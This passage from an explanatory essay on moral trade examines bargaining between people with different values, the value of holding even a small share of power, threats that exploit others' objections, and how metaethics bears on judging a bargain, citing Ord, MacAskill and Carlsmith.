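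Linear values make it difficult to settle the difference by trade. As people become richer, they may satisfy their other wants and start competing for every remaining galaxy. If each has a very particular use in mind, no hybrid of those uses may be good enough. The Forethought essay concludes that if people can prevent destructive threats, only those with linear values are likely to miss out on most of the value they could have had. MacAskill's best guess is that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5–10% of its potential value.

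The parties also have to keep their promises. Ord points out that Victoria needs to know whether Paul has given up meat and whether he would have done so anyway. Even Paul may not know the second. Idealised agents would know both, but might still be unable to trade. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, people should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it wouldn't damage anyone's reputation. If Lena would break the deal after Karim had kept his side, he would know this in advance and refuse. A strict rule against breaking promises would make her a better trading partner. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break.

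Agreement may be easier to reach before reflection than after it. As the Forethought essay observes, nobody yet knows what they would value on reflection, so people might now accept a fair procedure that some of them would reject once they knew. Ines and Tomas are not in this position, because they already know which town each of them wants.

### Holding no power

Suppose Karim controls 5% of the resources and Lena controls 95%. Each finds the other's ideal worthless, but both value a hybrid at 90% of their own ideal. Without a deal, Karim gets 5% of the value he would get if all the resources went to his ideal. If he spends his whole share on the hybrid, Lena gains 4.5 percentage points. She could then move another 45% of all resources from her own ideal to the hybrid and be no worse off than without a deal. Half of the resources would produce the hybrid, and Karim would get 45%. He might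 have to settle for much less, because Lena will want some of the gain. If he had no resources, he would have nothing to offer her.

A small share of power can therefore produce a much larger share of the possible value. A commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary used this to explain why concentrated power is harmful, and MacAskill agreed. Suppose 10% of people share Karim's values. If one person chosen at random takes all the power, the people with those values still hold 10% of it on average, but there is a 90% chance that they hold none. If power is spread evenly, they are certain to hold 10%, which the hybrid could turn into as much as 90% of the possible value. The commenter added that people who seek power probably have worse values than average.

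Many people find a future shaped by many agents less worrying than one shaped by a single agent, even if none of the agents shares their values. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) says he hasn't found a strong argument for this view. Several agents might divide up the universe and fill their parts with paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, which is no better than paperclips alone for someone who values none of these things. Or the agents might bargain until they acted like a single agent with combined values, which an outsider might not share either.

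Carlsmith considers three replies. One of the agents might share the outsider's values, but then those values would have some power after all. Competition might prevent anyone from pursuing their aims to an extreme, though he can't think of a convincing example. Agents who have to live alongside each other might create something healthier than any would alone. He thinks this is worth exploring but doesn't see why the result would be better by the outsider's standards. Perhaps people who need each other's cooperation learn to be kind, but they have less reason to be kind to someone who can offer them nothing.

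The number of agents who hold power matters more for some outsiders than for others. Suppose a hundred agents hold all the power, and Karim, an outsider, would love the future that one of them would create but find the rest worthless. If they divide the universe equally, he gets a hundredth of it. If one of them, chosen at random, takes everything, he has a 1% chance of an ideal future. The two arrangements are equally good for him if his values are linear, but if they are satiable, a hundredth of the universe may be almost all he needs. If he finds all hundred futures worthless, dividing the universe doesn't help him.

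### Objections and threats

An even split works badly if one agent thinks the other's half is harmful. The earlier choice was between 1,000 lives with a welfare of 8, which is better on the total view, and 50 lives with a welfare of 100, which is better on the view with a critical level of 10. If two agents each hold one of these views and control half of the resources, they create 500 lives at 8 and 25 lives at 100. On the total view, this world is worth 6,500 out of a possible 8,000, or 81%. On the critical-level view, it is worth 1,250 out of a possible 4,500, or 28%, because the lives at 8 cancel much of the good of the lives at 100. No other division of resources between these two kinds of life would be better on both views.

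Sometimes two people's aims can't both succeed, as when each wants to own more galaxy-sized works of art than the other. If majorities decide what the future may contain, they could also ban things they object to, including those a minority values most. The Forethought essay compares this to the way most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a minority of people value highly.

People can also exploit each other's objections. Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats like this. The future loses at most 2 percentage points of its value if good and bad things matter equally, but it could be worse than extinction if bad things matter a hundred times as much. Ord imagines a milder case, in which someone starts eating meat in the hope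 that other people will pay him to stop.

Uniformly close agents have some protection against threats from each other. If Lena carried out a threat to create something Karim finds terrible, she would find it almost as terrible as he does. Two people who agree only on familiar cases don't have this protection.

### Does a bargain end the disagreement?

Suppose Ines and Tomas make their deal, so the first town is equal and the second is richer. They now have nothing to fight over, but if someone asks about the second town by itself, Ines will still say the equal plan would have been right, and Tomas will still deny it.

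They can both say that accepting the deal was right. According to speaker relativism, both speak truly because each prefers the deal to tossing coins, although they attribute different properties to it. Neither was ever mistaken, but they still disagree in attitude, since Ines would have liked both towns to be equal.

A realist will say that at least one of them is still wrong about the second town. The deal might also have been wrong. Ord notes that if moral realism is true, a trade could make the world worse by the correct standard even if nobody accepts that standard. He thinks trade is unlikely to do this overall, because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. For a realist, Ines may also have a reason to doubt her own view, because someone as careful as Tomas wants the richer plan. For a speaker relativist, she learns from his preference only what he might accept in a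 trade.

Ord doesn't think it matters for his theory whether moral views are more like beliefs or desires. People swap goods because they have different tastes, and investors trade shares because they have different beliefs about what the shares will be worth. So the fact that Ines and Tomas can bargain isn't evidence about what kind of disagreement they have. Vera and Otto could sell their aunt's house and share the money even if they agreed on every moral question.

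Metaethics affects how people judge the result of a bargain. The Forethought essay says that what ultimately matters is how good the world is, after trade, according to the correct moral view. A realist thinks the question of how good the world is has one answer, whoever asks it. If speaker relativism is true, the answer can depend on who gives it. The agent with the total view could truly say that the even split had achieved 81% of the possible value, and the agent with the critical-level view that it had achieved 28%.
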